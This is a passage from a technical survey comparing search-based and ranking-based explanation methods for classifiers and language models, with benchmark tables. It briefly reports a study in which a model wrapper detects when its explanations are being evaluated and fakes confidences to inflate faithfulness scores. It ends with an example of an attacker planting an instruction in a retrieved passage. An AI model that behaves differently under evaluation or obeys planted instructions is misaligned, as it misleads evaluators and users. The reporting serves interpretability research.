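| Evidence Inference | 33.97 | 23.65 | 25.27 | 38.71 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, Parallel Local Search did even worse than random guessing. Each of its ten runs had only 25 passes, and a run that short can hardly move from its random start. Fewer, longer runs might have done better at this budget, but Hase and colleagues had chosen ten runs for the larger budget.

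Searching for sufficient words takes fewer passes. On FEVER with standard models, Parallel Local Search scored −1.06 with 250 passes per level, better than LIME's −0.24. On SNLI with retrained models, cutting the budget from 1,000 to 250 passes worsened the search's score only from 14.16 to 15.30.

Hase and colleagues recommend LIME when the user wants explanations of many lengths, has little computation available and cares about Comprehensiveness. Otherwise they recommend Parallel Local Search. They defend the larger budget in the main comparison by arguing that many users want only one length, and that adding more lengths would leave the searches with too little computation without affecting the ranking. Each budget is reasonable for some users. Someone who wants a slider for the number of highlighted words needs all the lengths at once, and for long texts the ranking then appears to do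 better on Comprehensiveness.

More passes would probably help Parallel Local Search on long texts. On FEVER, it was still improving after 1,000 passes, while Random and Ordered Search had levelled off. A thousand passes is also few compared with the 39,060 that the backward search of Carter and colleagues would need for a 279-token text. Hase and colleagues say in their talk on the paper that studies of explanation methods very rarely discuss how much computation each method used, even though the results vary substantially with it.

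Madsen and colleagues also compared the two approaches on other models, which they had trained on masked text, and leave-one-out rankings occasionally scored better than beam search. They attribute this to the search being only approximate.

### Kept words that make the model more confident

Many of the Sufficiency scores were negative. The lowest were on Evidence Inference, where Parallel Local Search averaged −20.76 on standard models and LIME averaged −16.07.

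Suppose a model reads a full trial report and assigns a probability of 0.60 to the answer that the treatment raised survival. A set of words that also gives 0.60 has a Sufficiency score of 0, while a set that gives 0.98 has a score of −0.38, which counts as better. The second set may contain only the evidence in favour of the answer and leave out everything that lowered the probability. It would then summarise the case for the prediction well, but it would not explain why the model was only 60% confident.

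The score can fall further when the model's initial confidence is low, because that confidence has more room to rise. This probably contributes to the large effect on Evidence Inference, where the standard models were right only about 59% of the time.

Unfamiliar inputs may also contribute, since Hase and colleagues argue that they make it easier to find words that drive a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. On SNLI, Counterfactual Training raised the Sufficiency of Parallel Local Search from −1.65 to 14.16, so the near-perfect scores on standard models were a poor measure of how much evidence the words contained. On Evidence Inference, the score hardly changed, from −20.76 to −20.33. The kept words there may really be one-sided evidence, although Counterfactual Training doesn't rule out the influence of unfamiliar masks.

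In six of the ten Sufficiency comparisons, LIME's average score was already below zero, which means that its words had, on average, raised the model's confidence above its original level. Parallel Local Search won these comparisons by raising confidence even further, which for many purposes doesn't make an explanation better. An average below zero can still include some texts on which LIME's words lowered the model's confidence and the search's words did not. The Sufficiency results on SNLI are stronger evidence for search, because LIME's words left a loss of 20 to 27 points and the search removed all or about half of it.

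A user who wants to explain the model's actual confidence could instead search for the set of words that minimizes the absolute difference between the two outputs. Parallel Local Search would need no other change, since it only compares the scores of sets.

### Running times and newer searches

Equal numbers of passes don't take equal amounts of time. Hase and colleagues report how long each method took to explain 500 Evidence Inference texts at one sparsity level on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 graphics card. Dividing by 500 gives the time per text:

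| Method | Total | Per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| LIME | 2.5 hours | 18 seconds |
| Ordered Search | 3 hours | 22 seconds |
| Random, Taylor or Parallel Local Search | 5 hours | 36 seconds |
| Gradient Search | 10 hours | 72 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 11 hours | 79 seconds |
| Anchors | 17 hours | 122 seconds |

These are upper limits, because Evidence Inference has the longest texts. In their talk, Hase and colleagues said Parallel Local Search takes about 2 seconds, presumably for a shorter input. Its ten runs can share each batch of forward passes, so it is much faster than running ten searches one after another. For all four lengths at the full budget, though, it would take about 2.4 minutes per Evidence Inference text, compared with 18 seconds for LIME.

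Researchers have since looked for faster searches, mostly for images. A greedy search adds one image region at a time and rescores every remaining candidate at each step, as the backward search of Carter and colleagues does. *PhaseWin* (2026) needs fewer model passes because it discards weak candidates early and examines only the promising ones closely. *Less is More* (2025) builds the order from both ends, filling the bottom of the list with the least useful regions it finds during the search.

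Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, drop the requirement for an order. Their method, TRACE, samples sets of exactly k regions, keeps the best-scoring ones, makes the regions in them more likely in the next round, and samples again. Like Random Search it tests whole sets, but it learns from earlier draws. Gu and colleagues also used the result as a starting point for greedy search. The insertion score in this table is the model's average confidence as regions reappear in the chosen order, for images that the classifier CLIP RN101 had labelled correctly:

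| Search | Insertion score (higher is better) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 4,080 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 |
| Best pair of larger blocks, then greedy | 0.704 | 3,390 |

PhaseWin used less than half the passes, but its quality was considerably lower on this model. The last row comes from a simpler method that divides the image into larger blocks and tests them in pairs. Its success suggests that starting with combinations can improve a search that otherwise adds one region at a time.

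For text, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same model runs for every explanation length. Like LIME, it runs the model on random masked copies of the input, but it fits decision trees to the outputs instead of a linear model, because trees can represent interactions between words. An integer program, a standard tool for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, then finds the words whose removal should change the output most according to the trees. Changing the number of words means solving the program again, which takes negligible time and no further runs of the original model.

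Butler and colleagues found sets that changed the model's output by over 20% more than sets chosen from a linear ranking, using the same number of masked copies. They tested texts of 256 to 512 words with DistilBERT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as well as other kinds of input. The result supports the central finding of Hase and colleagues on a newer and larger model, though it measures the effect of removing words, not whether the kept words are sufficient. The test also used many more copies, with 16,384 runs of the model for a 256-word text, about four times as many as Parallel Local Search used for all four lengths together.

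## Searching for the best score on the test itself

Besides testing whole sets of words, Parallel Local Search had another advantage over LIME in the comparison on six datasets. It optimised the same scores used to compare the methods, while LIME optimised the fit of a linear model. Zhou and Shah argue that explanation methods should routinely optimise the metrics used to judge them. If a high score on some metric makes an explanation good, we can search for the explanation with the highest score instead of inventing a definition of importance and hoping that it scores well.

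They call this property of a metric solvability. With the metric m arranged so that higher is better, an explanation e* solves m for an input x if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

An explanation method can search for e* because it has access to everything needed to compute m: the input, the explanation and the model. Measuring accuracy, by contrast, requires the correct labels, which a classifier can't see.

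For a classifier with two labels, leave-one-out scoring already achieves the best possible score on one metric, which checks whether removing an explanation's top word changes the predicted label. The method ranks first the word whose removal most lowers the model's confidence in the predicted label, so no other word can do better. With three or more labels this can fail, because removing a different word may lower that confidence less but still leave another label with a higher score.

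### A beam search over rankings

Hase and colleagues allowed a separate set of words at each sparsity level. Zhou and Shah search for a single ranking of all L words, and average Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency over every length from no words to the full text. They then subtract the second average from the first. The model's confidence on the full input cancels out, which leaves

Δ = 1/(L + 1) × Σ over l from 0 to L of [f(top l words alone) − f(input without the top l words)]

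A ranking gets a high Δ if, wherever we cut it, the model is confident on the words above the cut and unsure on the words below.

A 19-word sentence has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ rankings, too many to try. But Δ is a sum with one term for each length, so a search can score an unfinished ranking by the terms it has so far. This makes a beam search possible:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking in the beam by each word it lacks, and add the new term to its score.
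3. Keep the B best rankings, and repeat until they include all the words.
4. Return the best one.

On the four-word review, a beam of one goes as follows:

| Top words | Alone | The other words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **not** | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.00** |
| great | 0.80 | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| superb | 0.78 | 0.94 | −0.16 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.81 | −0.71 |
| **not, great** | 0.79 | 0.38 | **0.41** |
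| not, superb | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| not, bad | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| **not, great, superb** | 0.81 | 0.10 | **0.71** |
| not, great, bad | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Of all 24 rankings, "not", "great", "superb", "bad" has the highest Δ. The terms for no words and for all four cancel out, so its Δ is (0.00 + 0.41 + 0.71)/5 = 0.224. This is the same as the Shapley ranking, and its top two words give only 0.79, while "not" and "bad" give 0.90. The pair "not" and "bad" scores low on Δ because the model is still fairly confident, at 0.82, when those two words are removed. So even a perfect search for the highest Δ can miss the best sufficient pair.

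Each candidate takes two forward passes, one for the top words and one for the rest. A single beam therefore takes about L(L + 1) passes for a text of L words, or 380 for a 19-word sentence and 90,300 for a 300-word review. Zhou and Shah's software can also rank whole sentences, which would reduce the search to 240 passes for a review of 15 sentences.

### Results on film-review sentences

Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words, leaving out those close to neutral. They removed words by deleting them from the sentence and used a beam width of 100.

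| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

No ranking of a 19-word sentence can get a Δ above 0.90, because the first and last terms always cancel. A Δ of 0.720 is therefore closer to the limit than it seems.

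The search leads the table because it chooses a ranking by its score on the test itself and evaluates words together. Its lead can't come from giving up rankings, since every method in the table returns one. The same two differences may explain some of the gap between search and LIME in the comparison on six datasets.

The lead over LIME also comes mostly from Comprehensiveness, which accounts for 0.058 of the 0.071 difference. LIME's Sufficiency was already close to zero, and an average over every length gives little information about the shortest sets, so these results are weak evidence that the search finds better short explanations.

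Zhou and Shah also varied the width of the beam:

| | B = 1 | B = 5 | B = 10 | B = 20 | B = 50 | B = 100 | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.649 |
| Seconds | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.72 | 2.85 | 4.37 | 4.75 |

A single-beam search, which adds the best next word at each step, gets about two-thirds of the improvement over LIME in less than a tenth of the time. I don't expect that speed advantage to hold on long texts, because the search's number of passes grows with the square of the text's length, while LIME's depends on how many masked copies the user asks for.

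### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The objection here is that a method judged on the objective it optimises has to win, unless its search is very poor. The score of 0.720 shows that beam search works as a search method, but it can't show that the explanations are faithful.

Zhou and Shah also observe that any explanation method can become a metric if we score explanations by how close they are to that method's output, which strengthens the objection. LIME would get a perfect score on the metric "closeness to LIME", but that wouldn't show that its explanations are good. The choice of metric therefore needs a separate defence, and Zhou and Shah defend Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency mainly by saying that they are by far the most widely used.

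They did test whether the search had merely exploited the formula, starting with four metrics that it had not optimised:

| Method | Label changes when the top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Agreement with single-word removals (higher is better) | Steady rise as words return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
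| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |

The search ranks first on only one of the four metrics and third on two others. The metric on which it ranks first is closely related to Comprehensiveness, since both measure how the prediction changes as the top-ranked words are removed in order.

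A random ranking beat every method on the last metric, with a score of 0.599. The metric measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are put back from least to most important. A good ranking of the words in a positive review puts a word like "boring" at the bottom, so the first words put back lower the model's confidence before later ones raise it. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is flawed, and the random ranking's score supports their conclusion.

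A search could also exploit quirks of the model. If deleting a word greatly weakens the prediction for just one fragment of the sentence, the search might rank that word highly because of that single result, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many fragments. To check for this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's place in the ranking, sorted the words again and recomputed the scores. If the high scores depended on a few lucky fragments, they should drop sharply.

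As the noise increased, the search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' on Comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed before the label changes. But the search still led on both when the noise had a standard deviation of four places, enough to make two words four places apart swap about a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that the search's lead doesn't come from isolated flukes. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model responds oddly to most fragments, because those responses would survive the noise, and Zhou and Shah set aside the question of off-distribution inputs.

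They also compared the rankings with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. The search came second to LIME. This comparison tests faithfulness only if the model relies on the words people find emotive, which is plausible for an accurate sentiment classifier but not certain.

### Planted words

A stronger test uses an answer that the search can't compute. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted anything, and then planted words that predicted the new labels. A short addition was one word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", at the start or end. A long addition was a sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "This is a great movie!" In the replacement version, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" in one class and "the" in the other.

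In the symmetric version both classes got planted text, and in the asymmetric version only one did. If a review has w planted words, precision is the share of them that the explanation puts in its top w places:

| Method | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
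| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The search has a clear lead only on asymmetric long additions. Deleting the planted sentence in that case leaves an ordinary review, which the model has learned to put in the other class, so its confidence in the original class drops sharply and the Comprehensiveness score is high. With symmetric additions, deleting the sentence leaves a review with no planted text. The model was never trained on such reviews, so it has not learned to put them in the other class. The search would have to replace words to turn one class into the other, and it can only delete them.

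The gradient's results fit worst with the idea that a better score means a better explanation. Its Δ on ordinary reviews was by far the worst of the real methods. Yet on symmetric long additions, it was slightly more precise than the search, and every planted word was in the top 37% of its ranking, compared with the top 64% for the search.

Precision is a rough measure for long additions, though. A model can recognise "This is a great movie!" from "great" alone, so an explanation that leaves out "is" and "a" may be right about the model and still lose points.

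Bastings and colleagues checked more carefully what their models relied on. They confirmed that a model trained on data with planted tokens was almost always right on texts where those tokens decided the label, while a model trained on the original data was right only half the time. Some of the planted tokens affected the label only in pairs. In one design, the order of two tokens determined the label, and in another, a token counted only if a second token was also present.

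Such pairs should suit a search for the same reason "not" and "bad" do. LIME's precision on BERT fell from at least 0.98 on single planted tokens to between 0.59 and 0.88 on the pairs, even with 3,000 masked copies. But ranking tokens by the size of the gradient found the pairs with a precision of at least 0.87, so a ranking can recover tokens that work only together. Bastings and colleagues didn't test a search, and Zhou and Shah didn't plant pairs of this kind, so neither study shows whether a search would have done better.

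### Changing the model to raise the score

The experiments above hold the model fixed and look for a better explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* instead keeps the explanations the same and wraps the model in a program that detects when an explanation is being tested. The program includes a classifier trained to distinguish between an original text, an explanation's words alone, and a text without those words. The program sends original texts to the original model, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. It outputs a confidence of 1 in the predicted label for the explanation alone, and a confidence of 0 for the text without it.

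On film reviews, with the top 10% of words by attention as the explanation, the wrapper raised Comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, even highlighting words at random scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it. The detector didn't have to be perfect; for the attention explanations, it was right about 93% of the time.

This shows that the scores depend on how a model treats fragments that its users may never send it. It doesn't show that Zhou and Shah's search found bad explanations, because an honest developer has no such wrapper. A comparison between two methods on one model can still be fair, but a difference in scores between two models' explanations may reflect only how the models handle fragments.

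The paper also defeats a proposed remedy called EVAL-X, which scores an explanation with a separate classifier trained on randomly masked texts. It picks the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without testing how the model responds to any of them, whereas a search has to run the model it is explaining. With ten such words, the separate classifier was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. The paper treats a drop of less than 10% as passing the test.

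Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared explanations with random sets of words of the same size. This comparison is a useful check on a ranking but a weak one on a searched explanation, because the search chose its words for scoring better than other sets.

Madsen and colleagues try to make the score worth optimising by fine-tuning their models to handle masked text, which leaves a search less odd behaviour to exploit. They apply Zhou and Shah's beam search to these models. They also change the test so that it masks the top-ranked words, such as the top 10%, recomputes the ranking on the rest, and repeats until every word is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if the model's performance falls further than it does with random masking. Recomputing deals with redundancy, since "superb" can move up the ranking once "great" is masked.

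On these models, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than methods that use gradients. Results were more mixed in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted tokens on BERT, where LIME did better than Integrated Gradients but usually worse than the size of the gradient. The two studies used different models and tasks. Madsen and colleagues' test also works by masking words, so it may favour methods that do the same.

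### Words that are enough and words the model used

An explanation can get a perfect score on a model that handles masked text well and still mislead, as in the earlier example of counting 8s and 1s. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to compare the counts of any two digits, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Its internal states showed that the first layer separates the two relevant digits from all the others, so the counting happens in the next layer. The network therefore uses every 8 and every 1, but an exact search for the smallest set of digits that keeps the answer always returned a single digit.

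De Cao and colleagues found the same hindsight bias with the SQuAD question about where the Broncos practised. The exact search kept little except "Stanford University" and dropped the question. A model that has to select an answer from the text will select "Stanford University" if it is given nothing else, but that doesn't mean it didn't use the question when it was given the whole passage.

Hase and colleagues replied that the objective is at fault, not the search. De Cao and colleagues' measurements give this some support. They measured how far several methods' explanations of the digit network's internal states diverged from the known answer, where 0 is a perfect match. Exact search scored 0.27, the same as Integrated Gradients, which doesn't search.

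The reply doesn't specify the right objective, and the two standard scores don't supply it. For example, in a list with five 8s and two 1s, one 8 is enough for Sufficiency. For Comprehensiveness, removing three 8s is enough to change the answer, because the 8s then no longer outnumber the 1s. Neither score rewards selecting the 1s, since removing them only strengthens the answer.

A complete ranking does better here than a small set. If the model's confidence grows with the surplus of 8s, Zhou and Shah's search will put the 8s first, the irrelevant digits in the middle and the 1s last. Shapley values will give every 8 the same positive score, every 1 the same negative score and every other digit zero. That comes close to describing counting, but we lose the description if we show only the top few digits.

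De Cao and colleagues address this by limiting the information available to the explanation method. They train a second network to read the model's internal states up to a chosen layer and predict which tokens can be removed without changing the output. It trains on the whole dataset, so it can't tailor its choice to a single output it has already been given. It discarded nothing from the first layer of the digit model and everything except the 8s and 1s from the next. When they instead optimised the choice separately for each SQuAD example, the explanation again looked like the result of an exact search.

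This gives "used" a workable meaning: the model still needs a token at a given layer if the second network can't learn to discard it there. The definition depends on how much the second network can learn, so other definitions could also be reasonable. But it supports Hase and colleagues' point that finding the words a model used is a different task from finding the words that are enough for its answer.

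Training on masked text would help with part of the problem. Suppose the list has ten random digits and the model treats a masked digit as unknown. With one 8 visible and nine digits masked, "more 8s than 1s" is right only about 66% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would not be highly confident. A search that required high confidence would have to reveal more digits, but it would still avoid the 1s wherever it could, because revealing a 1 lowers the model's confidence.

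## Finding the context a language model needs

A sentiment classifier makes one prediction for a whole review. A language model predicts a new word at every position in a text, and each prediction can depend on different earlier words, so each needs its own explanation. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best explanation of a predicted word yₜ like this:

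best explanation of yₜ = the smallest set S of earlier words for which yₜ is the model's most probable next word given S alone

In one example, a sentence reports that on Tuesday the Supreme Court turned down a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can predict "constitutionality" from just "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". This set of words leaves out "on Tuesday", which gives no clue to the next word.

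This definition only requires the predicted word to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, with no confidence threshold. Even so, a meaningless fragment is less likely to pass this test by accident than with a two-label classifier, which must output one of its two labels for any input.

### Building a set one word at a time

Finding the smallest set exactly is intractable in general, so Vafa and colleagues use an approximate method called greedy rationalization:

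1. Start with the word just before the prediction, because a transformer computes its next-word prediction at that position.
2. Try adding each of the other earlier words, and keep the one that gives yₜ the highest probability.
3. Repeat until yₜ is the most probable next word.

The "constitutionality" set contains "the" because the search began with it. In another example, the set so far is "dogs" and the word to explain is "bark". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13 and adding "The" gives it 0.04, so the search adds "loud".

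Building up a set of words one at a time takes much less computation than backward selection when a few words are enough. In a context of 1,000 tokens, a full backward selection takes 500,500 forward passes, most of them on long inputs. Building a set of ten tokens takes at most about 10,000 passes, all on inputs of ten tokens or fewer.

Vafa and colleagues measure computation by the comparisons made in attention, which compares every token with every other, so a pass over j tokens takes about j² comparisons. With t tokens of context, step j tries up to t candidates and takes about j²t comparisons. Finding a set of m tokens therefore takes on the order of m³t comparisons, while one ordinary pass over the full context takes about t². For ten tokens out of 1,000, both formulas give a million.

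That comparison slightly understates the computation the search needs, because the rest of a transformer's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the search would process more than 50 times as many tokens as one ordinary pass. The search is still fast in practice. On GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, greedy rationalization averaged 0.30 seconds per prediction on short test prompts. It took 1.22 seconds when the model received the full prompt with the unused words masked, and exhaustive search took over a minute.

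If greedy rationalization starts from no words and uses a threshold of 0.85 instead of its usual stopping rule, it amounts to the forward search that Carter and colleagues rejected in favour of backward removal. On the four-word review, it then returns all four words, although "not" and "bad" are enough.

The original stopping rule would have ended the search at "great", since 0.80 already makes "positive" the more probable label. The problem is therefore worse when the target is strict. One repair that takes little computation is to try removing words from the finished set. Here, dropping "superb" leaves the probability at 0.94, and then dropping "great" leaves it at 0.90 with the best pair remaining. The published algorithm has no such step, so its sets may not even be subset-minimal.

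Vafa and colleagues take the greedy idea from the set cover problem, where the task is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. The greedy method has a guarantee in that problem because a set never becomes more useful as others are added. The guarantee does not carry over to words, which can become more useful as others are added. For example, "bad" is harmful until "not" is present.

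### Training GPT-2 on text with gaps

GPT-2 learned from unbroken text, but the search gives it a few scattered words. The correct probability for such an input would average over everything that could fill the gaps. If only the second of three words is missing, the average is

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ over k of f(y₃ | y₁, k) × f(k | y₁)

where f is the model's own prediction and k runs over every possible second word. With hundreds of gaps the sum is out of reach, and GPT-2 does not approximate it on its own. When the only visible word is a "the" anywhere but in first position, its top prediction is another "the".

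Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-2 with random word dropout, which hides words during training, as Counterfactual Training does for classifiers. If every subset of a 1,024-token context were equally likely, 99% of the subsets drawn would have between 464 and 560 tokens, and the chance of drawing one with fewer than ten would be below 10⁻²⁸⁴. The model would never be trained on sets as small as those the search finds. So they left the context complete half of the time, and otherwise drew a random length and then a random subset of that length. The fine-tuning took 15 hours on one graphics card and did not worsen predictions on full text.

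It also made the explanations shorter. On one set of test prompts, the average greedy set shrank from 13.1 tokens to 7.1. When Feng and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about fragments, their sets grew instead. The two results are compatible. The classifiers had been too confident on fragments, so almost any leftover word was enough. GPT-2 had made odd predictions on fragments, so the search probably had to add more context before the right word came first.

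### Shorter sets, with some stray words

Each of those test prompts contains one clue and one irrelevant sentence. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a bad dream about a grandmother, and then says they were staying in the capital. GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo" with or without the dream. Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationalization with rankings on 175 such prompts. For each ranking, they added words in order until the fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted the right word.

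| Method | Average tokens in the set | Size relative to the smallest sufficient subset | Sets with no word from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 times | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 times | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 times | 13% |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 times | 6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 times | 0% |
| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 times | 1% |

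For every method, at least 99% of the sets included the clue. The greedy sets were close to the smallest possible, but this comparison covers only the 40 prompts on which exhaustive search finished, all with a smallest set of six tokens or fewer. Greedy sets may be further from the smallest size when a prediction needs more context. Of the greedy sets, 57% also included a word about the dream or its equivalent, which GPT-2 demonstrably did not need.

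The table also leaves out the strongest ranking methods. Single-word perturbation came closest to search on the beer reviews, and LIME usually did on the six classification datasets. Vafa and colleagues tested only gradients and attention, so the gap between searching and ranking is probably smaller than it looks here.

The sets were compared with human judgement on 107 passages from Lambada, a collection of story excerpts whose last word is hard to guess without the wider passage. One person ranked the most informative words, and a second person saw them one at a time until guessing the last word. People needed six words on average, while greedy rationalization needed 17.9 tokens and the rankings needed between 48.7 and 73.9. The greedy sets also overlapped more with the human ones, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.28 for the best ranking, attention over all layers.

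Much of that lead comes from length, since a set of 49 tokens can't closely match a set of six. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first five tokens, the attention ranking agreed with people better than the greedy search did. The ranking would therefore have been the better choice for showing a reader five plausible words, though the search was better at finding a set that was enough for the model to make its prediction.

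Translation gave a similar result. For 500 German–English sentence pairs, people had marked which source words correspond to each translated word. The greedy sets averaged 4.9 tokens and had an F1 of 0.24, while the rankings needed at least 10.2 tokens and reached at most 0.16. But the first source word the search chose was right 64% of the time, slightly less than the 66% for attention over all layers.

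Another test joined two unrelated sentences, so the translation of one should not depend on the other. Greedy sets contained an average of 0.12 words from the wrong source sentence, compared with 0.40 for gradient size, the best ranking method. However, 9% of greedy sets contained at least one such word, compared with 6% of gradient-size sets.

### How far back a model has to read

Prompts now often run to thousands of tokens. Each extra token doubles the number of possible subsets, and each pass over a long prompt takes more compute. Allowing only certain sets can keep the search practical. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considered only unbroken stretches of text that end just before the prediction. It started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the stretch in steps of 16, or 64 for long documents. With steps of 64, a 7,000-token context has about 110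 candidates.

The minimal context length is the length of the shortest stretch at the end of the context that is enough for a model to predict the next word. The stretch is enough if the model's top prediction is the word that really comes next and its probability is at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. In tests on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B with contexts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The tests used six kinds of text, including news, government reports and book chapters.

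This figure covers only words that the model already predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, many of which are probably easy to predict. It also depends on what counts as the same prediction. When Vakilian and colleagues required the probabilities of all likely next words to stay close to their original values, the models needed considerably more context. Under the strictest setting, they needed nearly all of the context for many of the shorter texts.

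If the last 96 tokens are enough, the smallest sufficient subset has at most 96 tokens. But a small sufficient subset can include words from much earlier in the text. If predicting "Tokyo" requires "Japan", which appears only once, 2,000 tokens earlier, the minimal context length is at least 2,000, even though a handful of words may be enough. A search over subsets is therefore most useful in the remaining 20–25% of cases, where the last 96 tokens are not enough.

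Detecting those cases takes little compute. Vakilian and colleagues ran the model once more on only the last 32 tokens and measured how far its prediction moved from the original. A large shift identified 80–90% of the predictions that needed distant context, and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of the others.

### Removing whole steps from a reasoning trace

Removing larger units also shrinks the search. Many language models write a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) looks for the minimal core of a trace, the smallest set of steps from which the model still gives its original answer.

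The search starts with the full trace and repeatedly deletes the step whose removal does the least harm, as long as the answer stays the same. It stops when removing any single remaining step would change the answer. A trace of ten steps needs at most 55 checks, which is practical even for a large model. The resulting set of steps is subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest that preserves the answer.

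They tested GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The search cut the average trace from 9.9 steps to 5.3, and the models kept their original answer 86% of the time. It shortened traces most on school arithmetic, where GPT-5's fell from 9.8 steps to 3.8. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the smallest model's traces fell only from 10.2 steps to 6.7.

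The 86% is puzzling, because a search that deletes a step only when the answer stays the same should preserve every answer. The check during the search and the final test evidently sometimes gave different results, perhaps because a model can answer differently from one run to the next.

Chowdhury and Manocha also compared the search with a ranking that scores each step once, by leave-one-out, and deletes the lowest-scoring steps. These are the shares of original answers that survived, averaged over four of the question sets:

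| Method | 40% of steps removed | 50% of steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 57% | 47% |
| One-time ranking | 77% | 70% |
| Greedy search | 84% | 79% |

Searching helped, slightly more so when more steps were removed. However, the comparison tends to favor the search. When the search could not remove 40% or 50% of the steps without losing the answer, Chowdhury and Manocha used the closest set it had reached, which may have kept more steps than the ranking was allowed to keep.

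The cores also worked for other models. A different model given only the core reached the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the full trace and 64% for a random set of steps of the same length. In the beer reviews, a subset of words that was enough for one model was usually not enough for another. Whole steps are readable statements, so their effect probably depends less on one model's quirks than the effect of a few isolated words does.

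A minimal core describes how a model responds to written steps, not how it originally computed the answer. Chowdhury and Manocha do not claim to have found the model's internal reasoning.

### Tracing an answer to its source passages

When a language model answers from search results or uploaded documents, users may want to know which passages the answer came from. Most methods from 2025 and 2026 score the passages or tokens, and few search for a set of them.

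*TokenShapley* (2025) estimates a Shapley value for each token of the context and selects the tokens with the highest values. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) computes its scores from attention weights, which takes less computation than one extra forward pass. An earlier method that fits a linear model to the effects of removing passages, as LIME does, needs at least 32 passes.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate leave-one-out scores with much less computation. The method estimates the scores of all tokens together from random combinations of gradients, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. This holds if the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens fade out, an assumption supported by the paper's tests on Llama 3.2 1B.

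Scores that take less computation miss the same things as scores that take more. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of redundancy in which a model has to say when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the true date, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output that same date. Removing either one changes little, so leave-one-out gives both a low score.

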